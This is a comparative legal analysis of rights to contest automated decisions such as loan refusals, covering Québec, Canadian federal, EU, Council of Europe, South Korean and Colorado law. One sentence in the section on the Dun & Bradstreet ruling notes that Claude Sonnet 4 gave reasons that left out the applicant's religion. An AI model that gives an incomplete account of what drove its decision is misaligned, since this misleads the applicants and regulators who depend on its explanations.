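On paper, the chance to submit observations goes further than anything in the Declaration. It lets the applicant reach a person who can change the result, which is the hardest part of an appeal for an individual to arrange.

But the Act guarantees only that she can submit her observations. It doesn't state that the employee must reconsider the refusal, reply to her or give reasons for upholding it. The best argument for a duty to reconsider is that the employee must be "in a position to review the decision", which would be pointless if the company could ignore her letter. A court could well accept that argument, but the section still sets no deadline for either side, doesn't require a reviewer who took no part in the decision, and leaves open whether the reviewer decides afresh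 or only checks for calculation errors. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, this is a contestation standard, which leaves the details to the company.

The same Act gives companies a much better appeal. Before the regulator's staff impose a penalty on the credit union, they must give it notice of the failure and let it submit observations and documents. If they impose the penalty, the credit union has 30 days to ask for a review. A member of the Commission's oversight division who did not impose the penalty must deal with the request promptly and can confirm, cancel or change the decision, giving written reasons in clear terms. The credit union then has another 30 days to go to the Court of Québec. The legislature evidently knew how to write a detailed right of appeal, but it did not write one for the person the credit union refused.

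There are reasons to treat penalties and loan refusals differently. The state imposes penalties, which can reach millions of dollars, whereas a loan refusal is a private company's choice about its own money. A credit union that handled every refusal like a penalty would need a small tribunal to review them. Yet a deadline for replying and brief written reasons would take little work, and would give the applicant something to show the regulator if the review was a sham.

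The Québec government's guide fills a gap for public bodies by requiring them to tell the person, when they announce a decision, that she has the right to submit observations. They must also give her the information she needs to do so, such as the contact details of the employee who receives them. Section 12.1 doesn't expressly require companies to include this in their notice. A company that didn't mention the right could hardly claim to have given her an opportunity to use it, but clearer wording would have avoided the dispute.

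### Penalties, a school case and principles for public bodies

A company that fails to give notice, or to offer the chance to submit observations, risks an administrative penalty of up to $10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The regulator must weigh the number of people affected, the company's efforts to fix the problem and any compensation it has offered. A company can avoid the penalty by giving an undertaking to fix the problem and complying with it.

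None of this gets the applicant her loan. She can ask a court for punitive damages of at least $1,000, but only if the company infringed her rights intentionally or through gross fault and the infringement injured her. A credit union's forgetting to mention its scoring system would probably not meet that test. Penalties are more useful for dealing with a company that ignores thousands of applicants than for compensating one of them.

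In November 2022, before these sections took effect, the Commission d'accès à l'information ruled on the Val-des-Cerfs school service centre's use of an algorithm to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. The Commission treated the risk indicators as newly collected personal information, so the centre could not avoid the law by arguing that it had only rearranged data it already held. The case resembles the AlterEgo scenario that participants discussed in the Declaration's workshops. However, the ruling offers limited guidance on automated decisions, because the tool flagged pupils for attention and did not decide what would happen to them.

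Québec's ministry of cybersecurity and digital technology has also issued ten principles for public bodies that use AI. They include transparency, explainability and responsibility, so they partly overlap with the Declaration. A citizen who wants reasons for a ministry's decision is better off citing section 65.2, which explicitly gives her a right to them, than the principle of explainability. The principles are more useful for systems the section doesn't cover, such as those that only advise an official.

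According to the government's guide, a public body in Québec must assess the effects on privacy before it automates a decision, and consult its internal committee on access to information from the start. The guide recommends but does not require an analysis of the algorithm's wider impact, including bias.

The law may change soon. Section 88 required the Commission to report by 14 June 2026 on how the private-sector Act was working. Once the report is tabled, a committee of the National Assembly has a year to consider amendments. The most valuable amendment for applicants would be to replace "exclusively" with a broader word.

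### The federal Directive, step by step

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which dates from 2019, requires federal departments to do the wider assessment that Québec only recommends. It binds departments but not companies, and it covers systems that make an administrative decision about a client or an assessment related to such a decision. The government has amended it several times, most recently in 2025, when it gave older systems until June 2026 to meet the new requirements. The provisions that follow are from the version in force in April 2024, and its four impact levels are still in use.

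The Directive avoids Québec's problem with the word "exclusively" because it defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgment. The rules therefore still apply when an official approves the system's proposal or only consults its score.

The first step is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data and the likely effects on people. The department completes it and publishes the results before the system goes into use. The answers carry points, and the total places the system at one of four levels.

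| Level | Expected impact | How lasting | Notice to the public | Who may make the decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | None | The system alone | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | In plain language, wherever the service is offered | The system alone | Nobody in particular |
| III | High | Ongoing and hard to reverse | The same, plus a published description of the system | A human makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
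| IV | Very high | Permanent | The same as level III | A human makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

The line between levels II and III matters most because a person must make the final decision only from level III upwards. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has some influence over which side of the line its system falls on. From level II upwards, at least one outside expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. This is a real check, although the department chooses the expert. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official also formally approve the assessment before its release, which would at least identify who approved the score.

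The stress on reversibility is harder to defend, because the table measures how easily the government can change its decision more than how easily the person can recover from it. A department can reverse a benefit refusal in an afternoon, which points towards level II. But by then the claimant may have missed two months' rent and lost their flat, and reversing the decision won't get it back.

The second step is notice. Departments must give it before the decision, prominently and in plain language, whereas Québec allows it afterwards. At level I, however, departments do not have to tell people that a system was involved.

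The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive's earlier wording left it unclear what counted as a "meaningful explanation". The later text is more specific. For the least consequential systems, the department can publish a general explanation of common results. For more consequential ones, it must send the client an explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service. In Québec, the client would have to ask for the explanation. Many people who would never write to request one will read it if it comes with the decision letter.

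The same review noted that the Directive dealt with bias in data but not with bias from the model. Departments must now test for both before launch. They must also release government-owned source code, unless the system handles highly classified data or access to information law would exempt the code. If a vendor owns the code, the government must keep the right to examine and test the system and to bring in outside auditors. These rules fall short of clause 5.5 of the Declaration, but they settle what a department should do about software it doesn't own.

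At levels III and IV, the Directive is stricter than clause 9.2 of the Declaration on human involvement. A person must make the final decision, with no exception for time or circumstance, and people must be able to intervene at specific points before then. Staff must complete training, and at level IV the department must verify that they did. These requirements help make their decisions informed, though the Directive doesn't limit how many files an official may have to clear in a day.

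The rules on recourse, the last step, are the least detailed. Section 6.4.1 is a single sentence requiring departments to provide clients with "any applicable recourse options that are available to them". It creates no new appeal. The department must tell a claimant about any existing statutory right to ask for reconsideration or go to a tribunal. If judicial review is her only option, the department must tell her that she can hire a lawyer and go to court.

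A department that ignores the Directive answers to the Treasury Board. The consequences fall on the institution or its officials, and the Directive provides no compensation for the client. The Directive is binding, but the claimant is in a weaker position than the Québec borrower, who has rights under a statute and can complain to an independent regulator.

### Sorting visa applications

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how the Directive looks to applicants. It examines a system that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses to sort applications for temporary resident visas from abroad. The system is separate from Chinook, which is missing from the federal register and which the department describes as a Microsoft Excel tool, not as AI.

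The system sorts applications by complexity. It can automatically approve a straightforward applicant's eligibility, but an officer still checks for grounds to keep the person out, such as security. Only officers can refuse applicants, and the department says they don't see the sorting rules or the system's result for a file. Withholding this information is a thoughtful way to counter automation bias, because officers can't defer to a result they haven't seen. The protection is incomplete, since an officer who has to assess eligibility can probably guess that the system did not approve the file automatically.

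For the official side of their comparison, Das and colleagues read the department's impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. They sorted the contents using a framework that covers bureaucratic process, human discretion and the algorithm. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it, but only nine of the risk questions call for a long written answer. It refers to bias tests, audit trails and records of overridden results, but repeatedly describes them as not public.

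The assessment placed the system at level II. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms lower, at little or none, because the system only sorts files and automates only favourable findings. The reviewers praised the use of a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of simple questions that a person can follow. They suggested trying more complex models, including neural networks, but the department declined because those would be harder to explain. The department did what clause 5.1 of the Declaration calls for on intelligibility, and may have given up some accuracy as a result.

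For the applicants' side, the researchers collected posts on 23 September 2025 from five forums about Canadian immigration on Reddit, a discussion site.

| Forum | Posts collected |
|---|---|
| immigrationCanada | 993 |
| CanadaImmigrant | 952 |
| MovingToCanada | 617 |
| IRCCDiscussion | 463 |
| CanadaVisa | 202 |
| Total | 3,227 |

Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. Only three topics were specifically about temporary visas: reasons for refusal, delays, and when and how to apply. They made up about 5% of the collection, or roughly 160 posts, which the researchers then read closely.

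The study's title comes from a post about the writer's friend, who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada and had reported having $1,500 for it. The refusal letter stated that his assets were insufficient for the purpose of his travel. "Is this not enough?" the writer asked. Other users typically answered such questions with advice from their own cases, such as showing proof of property or an employer's letter approving the leave.

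From this comparison, Das and colleagues derived three asymmetries between the official account and applicants' experience:

- The epistemic asymmetry concerns knowledge. Officials and reviewers can follow the decision tree, while applicants have to guess at the criteria from one another's results.
- The jurisdictional asymmetry concerns place. The documents describe one set of rules for everyone, but applicants suspect that their nationality, their visa history or the office handling their file changes how the rules work for them.
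- The temporal-relational asymmetry concerns waiting. The assessment treats the effects as moderate and reversible, but applicants write about job offers that will lapse and, in one case, about parents who might not arrive before their daughter gave birth.

The third finding is the most damaging to the Directive because it holds whether or not the posters understood the system. A visa that arrives after the birth is too late, even if the department could easily reverse the refusal. The questionnaire could account for this with questions about how long people wait and what they typically lose in the meantime.

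The man with the layover received a poor explanation, but an officer refused him, because the system can't refuse applicants. His case is evidence that a human final decision doesn't guarantee good reasons, and it would be just as troubling if the department used no automation. It also shows that clause 5.1 of the Declaration can be met in practice when clause 5.2 is not, since the makers understand this system well but applicants still don't know how much money is enough.

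The method can't show whether the sorting caused any of the problems people described. The researchers did not examine the system or individual files, and they had no figures from before its introduction for comparison. A long wait could come from the sorting, a surge in applications or a shortage of staff. The posts about nationality show only what applicants suspect, though the assessment gives outsiders little information to test that suspicion. Reddit users are also not a representative sample. People who were refused or waited a long time have more reason to post than people whose visas arrived on time, and deleted posts were missing. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and treat the posts as accounts of experience, not as a survey of opinion.

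They also argue that the benefits of sorting are uneven, because the simplest cases are processed faster while complex ones keep waiting. That is plausible, but sorting could also speed up complex cases, since officers who spend less time on easy files have more time for difficult ones. Determining which happened would require processing times for both groups from before and after sorting was introduced.

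### Private companies under federal law

If the applicant's lender is a bank, she relies on PIPEDA, a federal privacy statute for the private sector that took effect in 2001. It lets her see and correct the information the bank holds about her. She can also complain to the federal Privacy Commissioner, who investigates and seeks a resolution but can't issue binding orders.

According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the government has tried three times to replace it. Bill C-11, introduced in November 2020, died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election. Bill C-27 followed in June 2022 and died on 6 January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. The government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026.

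Bill C-27 is best known for its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but its privacy part mattered more for the loan applicant. That part would have given people a right to an explanation when a system made a prediction, recommendation or decision with a significant impact on them. But a member of the committee that studied the bill objected that, unlike Québec's law, it had no way to oppose the use of such a system or to have its decision reviewed, according to the record on openparliament.ca. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) was also aware of the issue, and its briefing materials on the bill include a separate sheet on the right to contest automated decisions.

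Bill C-36 does not include a separate AI statute, but it does fill that gap. Gowling WLG's summary says that section 63(6) lets individuals make written representations to a human employee who is able to review the decision. Canadian HR Reporter's *The most significant change to Canada's private sector privacy legislation* describes the same right for employees and job candidates. The right is easy to overlook; *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026) covers the explanation but omits the review.

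| | Québec's section 12.1 | Bill C-27 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Died in January 2025 | Before Parliament |
| What the system does | Makes the decision alone | Predicts, recommends or decides | Predicts, recommends or decides |
| Effect on the person | Any | Significant impact | Legal or similarly significant effect |
| Explanation | On request | On request | On request |
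| Chance to put a case to a reviewer | Yes | No | Yes, in writing |

Unlike Québec's law, Bill C-36 covers systems that assist human judgment as well as those that replace it, so a bank could not avoid it by having an officer approve each refusal. But the bill applies only where the effect is legal or similarly significant, a limit that Québec's law does not have. A refused loan should qualify, and Gittens and colleagues include credit among the uses that companies should be ready to explain. The couple in the Declaration's workshops, whose kitchen appliances reported their burgers to an insurer, might not qualify if their premium rose by only a few dollars. In Québec, they would be entitled to reasons for even a small increase if a system alone had set it.

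The explanation would also differ. The bank would have to disclose the type of personal information it used, where it came from and the principal factors. The source would help the woman with her namesake's debt, because it would show her which credit reporting agency to contact. The type would be less helpful, because "credit history" doesn't show that one of the debts belongs to someone else. She would have to make a separate request to see her file, whereas Québec's rule gives her the information itself along with the reasons.

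The federal right of review, as these summaries describe it, has the same weakness as Québec's in that it lets a person write to someone who can change the decision but doesn't entitle her to a reply. Requiring writing also disadvantages people who would explain themselves better by telephone. Parliament could fix both problems by adding a sentence or two while the bill is in committee.

Enforcement would be much stronger than it is now. A new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, compared with Québec's 2%. Once the authorities had established a breach, the people affected would have two years to sue for damages. The regulator doesn't exist yet, and creating it depends on a separate bill, C-34.

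The House of Commons had not begun second-reading debate on the bill by late August 2026, according to Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, reported on 19 September that the autumn session would decide the bill's fate. Even if the bill passes quickly, it might not help applicants soon. The law professor Michael Geist estimates that the new rules would take effect in about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Until then, a borrower refused by a Québec credit union's computer can put her case to someone able to change the decision, but PIPEDA gives no equivalent right to a borrower refused by a bank in the province.

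## Binding rules in Europe and elsewhere

In the European Union (EU), a binding right to contest automated decisions took effect about six months before the Declaration was launched in Montréal. The right is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and public bodies since 25 May 2018. Suppose the woman with her namesake's debt lives in Vienna, and a bank there uses the same points table to refuse her a loan.

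### The right to contest under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR starts with a prohibition, framed as a person's right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The bank may automate the decision only if that is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a national law, that law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them.

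Lawyers disagree about when automation is "necessary" for a loan, because banks lent money for centuries without it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed settling this in the banks' favour by allowing an automated decision to count as necessary even if a human could have made it.

The right to contest goes further than Québec's section 12.1, which only lets the borrower submit observations. The GDPR also gives the bank one month to tell her what it has done about her request, or why it has done nothing, and two more months if the request is complex. The bank otherwise designs its own appeal process. Article 22 doesn't require a new decision or a reviewer who took no part in the refusal, and it doesn't specify any grounds on which her appeal must succeed.

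If the bank ignores her, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, where she can claim compensation for any damage, including distress. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

The word "solely" raises the same problem as "exclusively" does in Québec. The EU Court of Justice addressed part of it on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

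A lender had refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a negative score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose information about the data it held and to delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

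The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. On SCHUFA's view, only the lender made a decision. The applicant would then have had no protection from either company, because the lender would not have known how the score was produced.

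This reasoning makes it harder for a bank to escape Article 22 by having an officer approve whatever the system proposes. The judgment is about scores from an outside agency, but a score that settles nearly every case has the same effect when the bank calculates it itself. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities already required meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority to change the decision.

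However, if the agency makes the decision, the applicant's right to human intervention applies against the agency, whose staff can change her score but can't lend her money. She may have to contest the score first and then go back to the bank. It is also unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. The Court gave no percentage, so a lender that refuses 70% of low scorers can argue that its officers are really deciding.

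### What the bank has to explain

Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. Where Article 22 applies, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. For years it was unclear whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The preamble mentions an explanation of the decision but does not itself create a right to one.

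*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, largely settled the question. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated CK as not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. CK then asked the city of Vienna, the responsible authority, to enforce the ruling. The city refused, although the agency had supplied nothing further, and CK had to go to court again.

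The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

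The Court suggested a counterfactual explanation, which clause 5.2 of the Declaration doesn't clearly require. The Vienna bank could follow that suggestion by telling the applicant that she would have been approved without the debt and with a longer employment record. The words "actually applied" also matter if the bank uses a language model, because reasons like Claude Sonnet 4's, which left out the applicant's religion, would not satisfy the judgment.

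The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority. This is a sensible compromise, and it gives the "relevant authorities" in clause 5.3 of the Declaration a concrete task. However, someone disputing a €10 phone contract would need unusual persistence to get that far.

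### A newer rule for consumer loans

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, deals with the loan applicant's problem more directly. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. National laws implementing it had to apply from 20 November 2026.

The directive applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so the bank cannot avoid it by having an officer approve the result. The applicant can ask the bank for a clear explanation, give her views and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the bank refuses her, it must also tell her that it used automated processing, that she can have a human assessment, and how to contest the refusal.

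These rules come closest to a full appeal of any in this comparison, but they don't specify who should conduct the review or how quickly. A directive also works through national law, so if a country is late in passing that law, the applicant generally can't rely on the directive against a private bank and would have to rely on the GDPR instead.

### Four provisions of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. High-risk systems include safety components of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and assessing a person's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, who use it. The Vienna bank is a deployer, and it is also the provider if it built the system itself.

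| Article | Who must act | For whom | Which systems | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | The provider | Nobody in particular | All high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| 26, use and notice | The deployer | The affected person, for notice | All high-risk systems; notice only for Annex III | Assign oversight to trained people with authority, and tell people that the system makes or assists decisions about them |
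| 85, complaint | The market surveillance authority | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Any system the Act covers | Take the complaint into account |
| 86, explanation | The deployer | The affected person | Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, which a system's overseers must be able to stay aware of. But it requires only that they can intervene, so a bank could comply while its system refused most applicants without anyone reading their files. Clause 9.2 of the Declaration is stricter, though the Act is more practical about working conditions because Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support.

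Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on an AI system's output even if a person made them, which is its main advantage over Article 15 of the GDPR. It applies only where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Neither Article 86 nor Article 85, which lets people complain to an authority, entitles the person to a new decision. That authority supervises AI systems, and the Act doesn't require it to do anything about the decision.

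The points table might fall outside the Act, which excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to any automated processing of personal data. The rest of this discussion therefore assumes that the bank has replaced its table with a model trained on past loans.

### What the digital omnibus delayed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. The earlier date applies to credit assessment, among other uses, as National Law Review notes.

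The official reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This was partly true. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development.

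| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | Applies since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market |
| Complaints under Article 85 | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| Explanations under Article 86 | Same date, but with doubtful effect |
| Human oversight and notice of high-risk systems | Postponed |

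The chatbot rule closely resembles clause 5.9 of the Declaration. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the rule applies whatever a system's level of risk, unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI.

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a copy of the provision that predates the omnibus, gives 2 August 2026. The omnibus didn't change that date, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date stands. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk was among those postponed to December 2027. The applicant could argue that the legislators changed the dates one by one and deliberately left this one unchanged.

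The bank would have the better argument, because under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly after it. Read literally, this exempts the bank's existing model from Article 86, as well as Articles 14 and 26, even after December 2027. The omnibus extends the exemption to further copies of the same type and model. A vendor that sold a scoring system to one bank in November 2027 could go on selling it to others for years, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. Systems used by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

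The omnibus also changed two rules that affect oversight and bias. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, but they must take measures to help them learn about it. The new Article 4a lets banks and other deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A bank could use such data to find out whether its postal code deduction falls mainly on one ethnic group. However, the article expressly creates no obligation for deployers to check for bias.

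Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time, because the Act still requires too much of companies. The extra 16 months are a real loss for affected people, though the GDPR still applies in the meantime and the omnibus leaves GDPR rights intact.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

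Article 14 of the treaty requires accessible and effective remedies when an AI system violates human rights. Countries must ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect those rights is documented and, where appropriate, given to the people affected. The information must be enough for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". Affected people must also have an effective way to complain to an authority. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards for people whose rights a system significantly affects. It also says countries should seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

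The phrase "substantially informed" would cover an officer who relied on a score, so the treaty avoids the problem with "solely". But it binds countries rather than banks, which is a weakness for the loan applicant. Each country must apply it to public authorities, but for private companies it may choose "other appropriate measures" instead of the treaty's own obligations. The remedies also cover only human rights violations.

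A country must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by it. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It had not received enough ratifications by the end of 2025. Canada's signature is a stronger political commitment than a university's declaration, but it doesn't yet give anyone in Montréal a remedy.

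### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both promotes and regulates the AI industry. It sets special duties for "high-impact" AI, which expressly includes loan screening. Companies that provide such systems must tell users in advance, manage risks and arrange for people to supervise the system. They must also have a plan for explaining its results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training, as far as technically feasible.

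The Act states as a general principle that affected people should be able to obtain a meaningful explanation, within technical limits, but it gives them no procedure for challenging a decision. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

The day after the Act took effect, Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, and three other groups objected that the "users" it protects are often the hospitals, banks and public bodies that use AI, rather than the people whose cases they decide. If the groups are right, the software company would have to notify the bank, but nobody would have to notify the applicant. As in the EU, she has a better claim under data protection law than under the new AI statute. Since March 2024, South Korea's data protection law has let people ask for an explanation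 of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, refuse to accept the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties.

### Colorado

The US state of Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the original law was due to begin in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, and the governor signed its replacement on 14 May. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court had temporarily blocked enforcement of the original law on 27 April.

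The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, so nobody can use it yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. As of 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still treated 1 January as the compliance date.

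The new law applies when a system "materially influences" a decision about lending, housing, jobs, education and certain other services. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, so an officer's approval doesn't take a refusal outside the law. For the loan applicant, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Before using the system, the bank gives notice of it, which can be a prominent public notice.
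2. Within 30 days of refusing her, it sends a plain description of the decision and the system's role, and explains her rights.
3. If she asks, it names the system and the types and sources of the data used, and tells her how to correct errors.
4. If she asks, it gives her "meaningful human review and reconsideration", as far as this is commercially reasonable.

The definition of meaningful review is better than anything in the Declaration. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". An officer who met this standard would read the letter from the applicant's employer about the takeover and have the power to act on it.

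The words "commercially reasonable" could undo much of this. A bank could argue that an hour of an officer's time costs more than it would earn on a small loan, and small loans are often the ones that poorer applicants need. The 2024 law had required human review on appeal if it was "technically feasible", which gave banks much less room to refuse, since a person can nearly always read a file. It also required the bank to state its principal reasons. The new law gives these to the reviewer but doesn't clearly guarantee them to the applicant, although federal credit law entitles her to the specific reasons for a refusal.

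The largest loss concerns discrimination through the postal code. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). State discrimination law still applies, and a court can divide the fault between the bank and the system's developer. But someone now has to discover the pattern and bring a case, whereas the old law would have required the bank to look for it.

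Enforcement will also be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 companies will normally have 60 days to fix a violation before facing action, provided it can be fixed and they did not act knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado General Assembly allotted $46,190 for the financial year in which the law takes effect, assuming the attorney general's department would need 0.4 of an additional employee. Even for the six months this covers, that is very little for a law that applies to lenders, landlords, employers and schools across the state.

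The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January and published an interim draft on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least another twelve months to comply. Crenshaw also objected that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" would not be binding. Affected people have reason to worry about that promise too, because when applicants never hear about their right to a review, the cause will usually be a bank's carelessness rather than malice. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

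California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but, unlike Colorado's, cover only systems that substantially replace human judgment, Zweifel-Keegan explains. This is closer to Québec's approach. Where the rules apply, the company must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. An applicant would therefore be better off in Colorado if an officer had actually studied the file, but would probably prefer California if a computer had refused the application on its own.

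### Who grants what

The table compares the main rules as they would apply to a refused loan.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Québec's section 12.1 | In force | With the decision at the latest | On request | An employee able to review the decision receives her observations | No express duty to reconsider |
| GDPR | In force | When the organisation obtains the data | On request | On request | Right to contest; normally a reply within a month |
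| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Due to apply through national laws since 20 November 2026 | With the refusal | On request | On request | Review of the assessment and the decision |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | From December 2027 | Article 86, with doubtful effect for now | Oversight of the system, from December 2027 | None; complaint to an authority |
| Framework Convention | Binds only countries that ratify it, once it is in force | Where appropriate | Enough information to contest the decision | Not specified | Remedies for human rights violations |
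| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force; no fines in the first year | To users, in advance | Where technically feasible | Supervision of the system | None |
| Colorado's 2026 law | From 1 January 2027 | Before the decision | The system's role, within 30 days | On request, if commercially reasonable | Reconsideration, on the same condition |

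## Whether the declarations shaped the laws

Law 25 entitles a refused borrower in Québec to be told the "principal factors and parameters" behind an automated decision. The Declaration had called for "the most important factors and parameters" in December 2018, 18 months before the government tabled the bill. Dilhac wanted the Declaration to guide legislation, so influencing the law's wording would be a real achievement. But the similar wording is weak evidence of influence, because the drafters of both texts may have read the same earlier law.

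### Five tests of influence

A declaration influenced a law if the law would have been different without it. The difference could be a new right, an earlier date or only a choice of words. Two texts can also be alike for other reasons, and five tests help to tell influence from resemblance.

| Test | What counts in favour | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | An unusual phrase appears in both texts | Both may have copied a third text |
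| Shared people | Someone who wrote the declaration helped to write the law | The person may have joined too late, or nobody may have listened |
| Explicit citation | The law's drafters credit the declaration | Drafters rarely name their sources, and may cite a text only for prestige |
| Timing | The declaration came out before drafting began | Every earlier text passes |
| Would the rule have existed anyway? | No other likely source leads to the same rule | The answer is always partly a guess |

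The last test matters most to an affected person, because a law could copy a whole sentence from the Declaration and still give her nothing she would not have had without it.

According to Mila, Dilhac sits on the Canadian government's AI Advisory Council, and his profile on the OECD's AI policy site lists him as a member of its expert network. But the government set up the council after the federal Directive had taken effect, and the OECD launched the network after adopting its principles. The appointments show that public bodies wanted his advice, but not that he shaped either text.

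### One phrase in three French texts

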